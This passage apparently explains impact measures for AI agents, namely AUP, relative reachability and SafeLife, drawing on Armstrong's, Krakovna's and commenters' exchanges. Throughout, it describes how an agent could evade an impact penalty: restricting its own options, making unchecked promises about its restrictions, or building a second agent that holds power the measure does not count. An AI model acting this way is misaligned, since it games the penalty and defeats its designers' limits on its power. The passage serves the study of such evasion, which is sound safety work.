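A designer could instead compute the penalty as if the agent still had all its original actions. A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up suggested that a system outside the agent could do this. In the SafeLife experiments, the network that supplied the auxiliary values stayed fixed while the agent trained, so a restriction that the network couldn't observe would not have changed the penalty.

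*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) describes a similar remedy. A student who wants to minimise her worst-case regret, which is how far she might fall short of the best available option, plans to play today and study tomorrow. On the second day, she plays again if she compares only the options still open, but studies as planned if she also includes the options she has already passed up. Keeping all the passed-up options in the comparison prevents such reversals as long as she learns nothing new.

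An impact measure that ignores restrictions on the agent can misjudge its impact, because some restrictions are real. For example, a robot that has broken its own legs can't reach the red button, but the measure would assume it can. Turner also thought the incentive was sometimes good, because an agent might become more powerful in a narrow way instead of gaining power in general.

The same commenter warned against a system that accepts the agent's claims about its restrictions without checking them. The agent could promise to follow whichever policy achieves its goals with the lowest penalty. If the system accepted this promise, it would leave every other policy out of the comparison and so use the own-policy score. Since the robot never goes to the red button, it would get no penalty for any later step.

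The commenter also doubted that an agent could restrict itself without losing anything, since breaking its own legs is an action that the model should include. This is a fair criticism of the example, but the robot would accept the 12-turn block even at some loss.

### Rollouts that imagine a different policy

The measure also depends on behaviour that won't occur, such as staying idle or pursuing the auxiliary reward. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong argued that an agent that can build a second agent could sometimes use it to avoid much of its impact penalty. He considers this one case of a more general problem, that a penalty defined by the agent's future options gives the agent a reason to restrict them.

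Krakovna replied in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the designer could limit the problem by choosing better auxiliary rewards. In Armstrong's example, the auxiliary reward is given only when the first agent presses the button, but the designer could reward a press by anyone. More generally, the designer could pick rewards that an idle agent never receives but that a second agent would inevitably trigger. Krakovna suggested a reward for reaching any state except the starting one. The inaction rollout stays in the starting state unless somebody builds a second agent, in which case it leaves at least once and the measure registers a difference.

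Armstrong objected that this would require a general definition of a second agent, which he suspected was impossible. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state. Armstrong also argued that giving the first agent some penalty for building a second one isn't enough. The first agent can take no-ops from then on and get no further penalties, so its total penalty may still be lower than for almost any other useful action.

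Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters, and her example shows why it is difficult. In a world where nothing else moves, a robot that takes one step to the side also leaves the starting state for good. Her auxiliary reward would penalize that step at least as much as building a second agent.

When rollouts use the agent's own policy, the behaviour they assume is what the agent will actually do. Armstrong accepted that this would prevent the evasion he had described for rollouts, but he didn't pursue the idea because he thought it would in effect turn the measure into an inaction baseline.

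In his scenario, the first agent does nothing once the second one is running. Its policy from then on is the no-op, so an own-policy rollout is the same as an inaction rollout. At the agent's last active step, the measure therefore compares the whole future with one in which the agent had already stopped, as an inaction baseline starting at that step would. Every later action is a no-op and adds no penalty.

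Gurkenglas, the commenter who had proposed penalising the imagined optimiser, objected that the two baselines agree only on the first step, because a stepwise baseline branches off again at every step. Armstrong replied that they agree in his scenario, where the agent takes only no-ops. The objection is right for an agent that keeps working, because its baseline branch is a one-step pause followed by the same work. This is why the robot that always breaks vases had a penalty of 1 instead of 10.

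In the grid world, own-policy rollouts would remove the robot's reason to block itself. Suppose both branches follow the robot's policy for at least eight steps, and the measure then evaluates how well the robot could reach the red button. Both branches end on the blue button, seven steps from the red one, so the robot gets no penalty on the straight path and collects 0.86p without blocking itself. But the measure no longer reflects that the robot passes within three steps of the red button. The penalty also depends on the robot's policy again, so several policies may be self-consistent.

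If the measure turns into an inaction baseline instead, the incentive to restrict future options remains. Armstrong describes the result as a change from limiting what an agent could do to limiting what it does, so a rule against gaining the power to press the red button becomes a rule against pressing it. In one version of his example, robots near the red button can also gain the ability to teleport. An agent under the first kind of limit can neither press the button nor learn to teleport, while an agent under the second can't press the button but can learn to teleport.

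Armstrong thought this undermined AUP much more than RR. AUP is meant to limit an agent's power, and a second agent can hold power that the measure doesn't count. RR is meant to keep enough options open, and under an inaction baseline, building a second agent doesn't exempt the first from that requirement.
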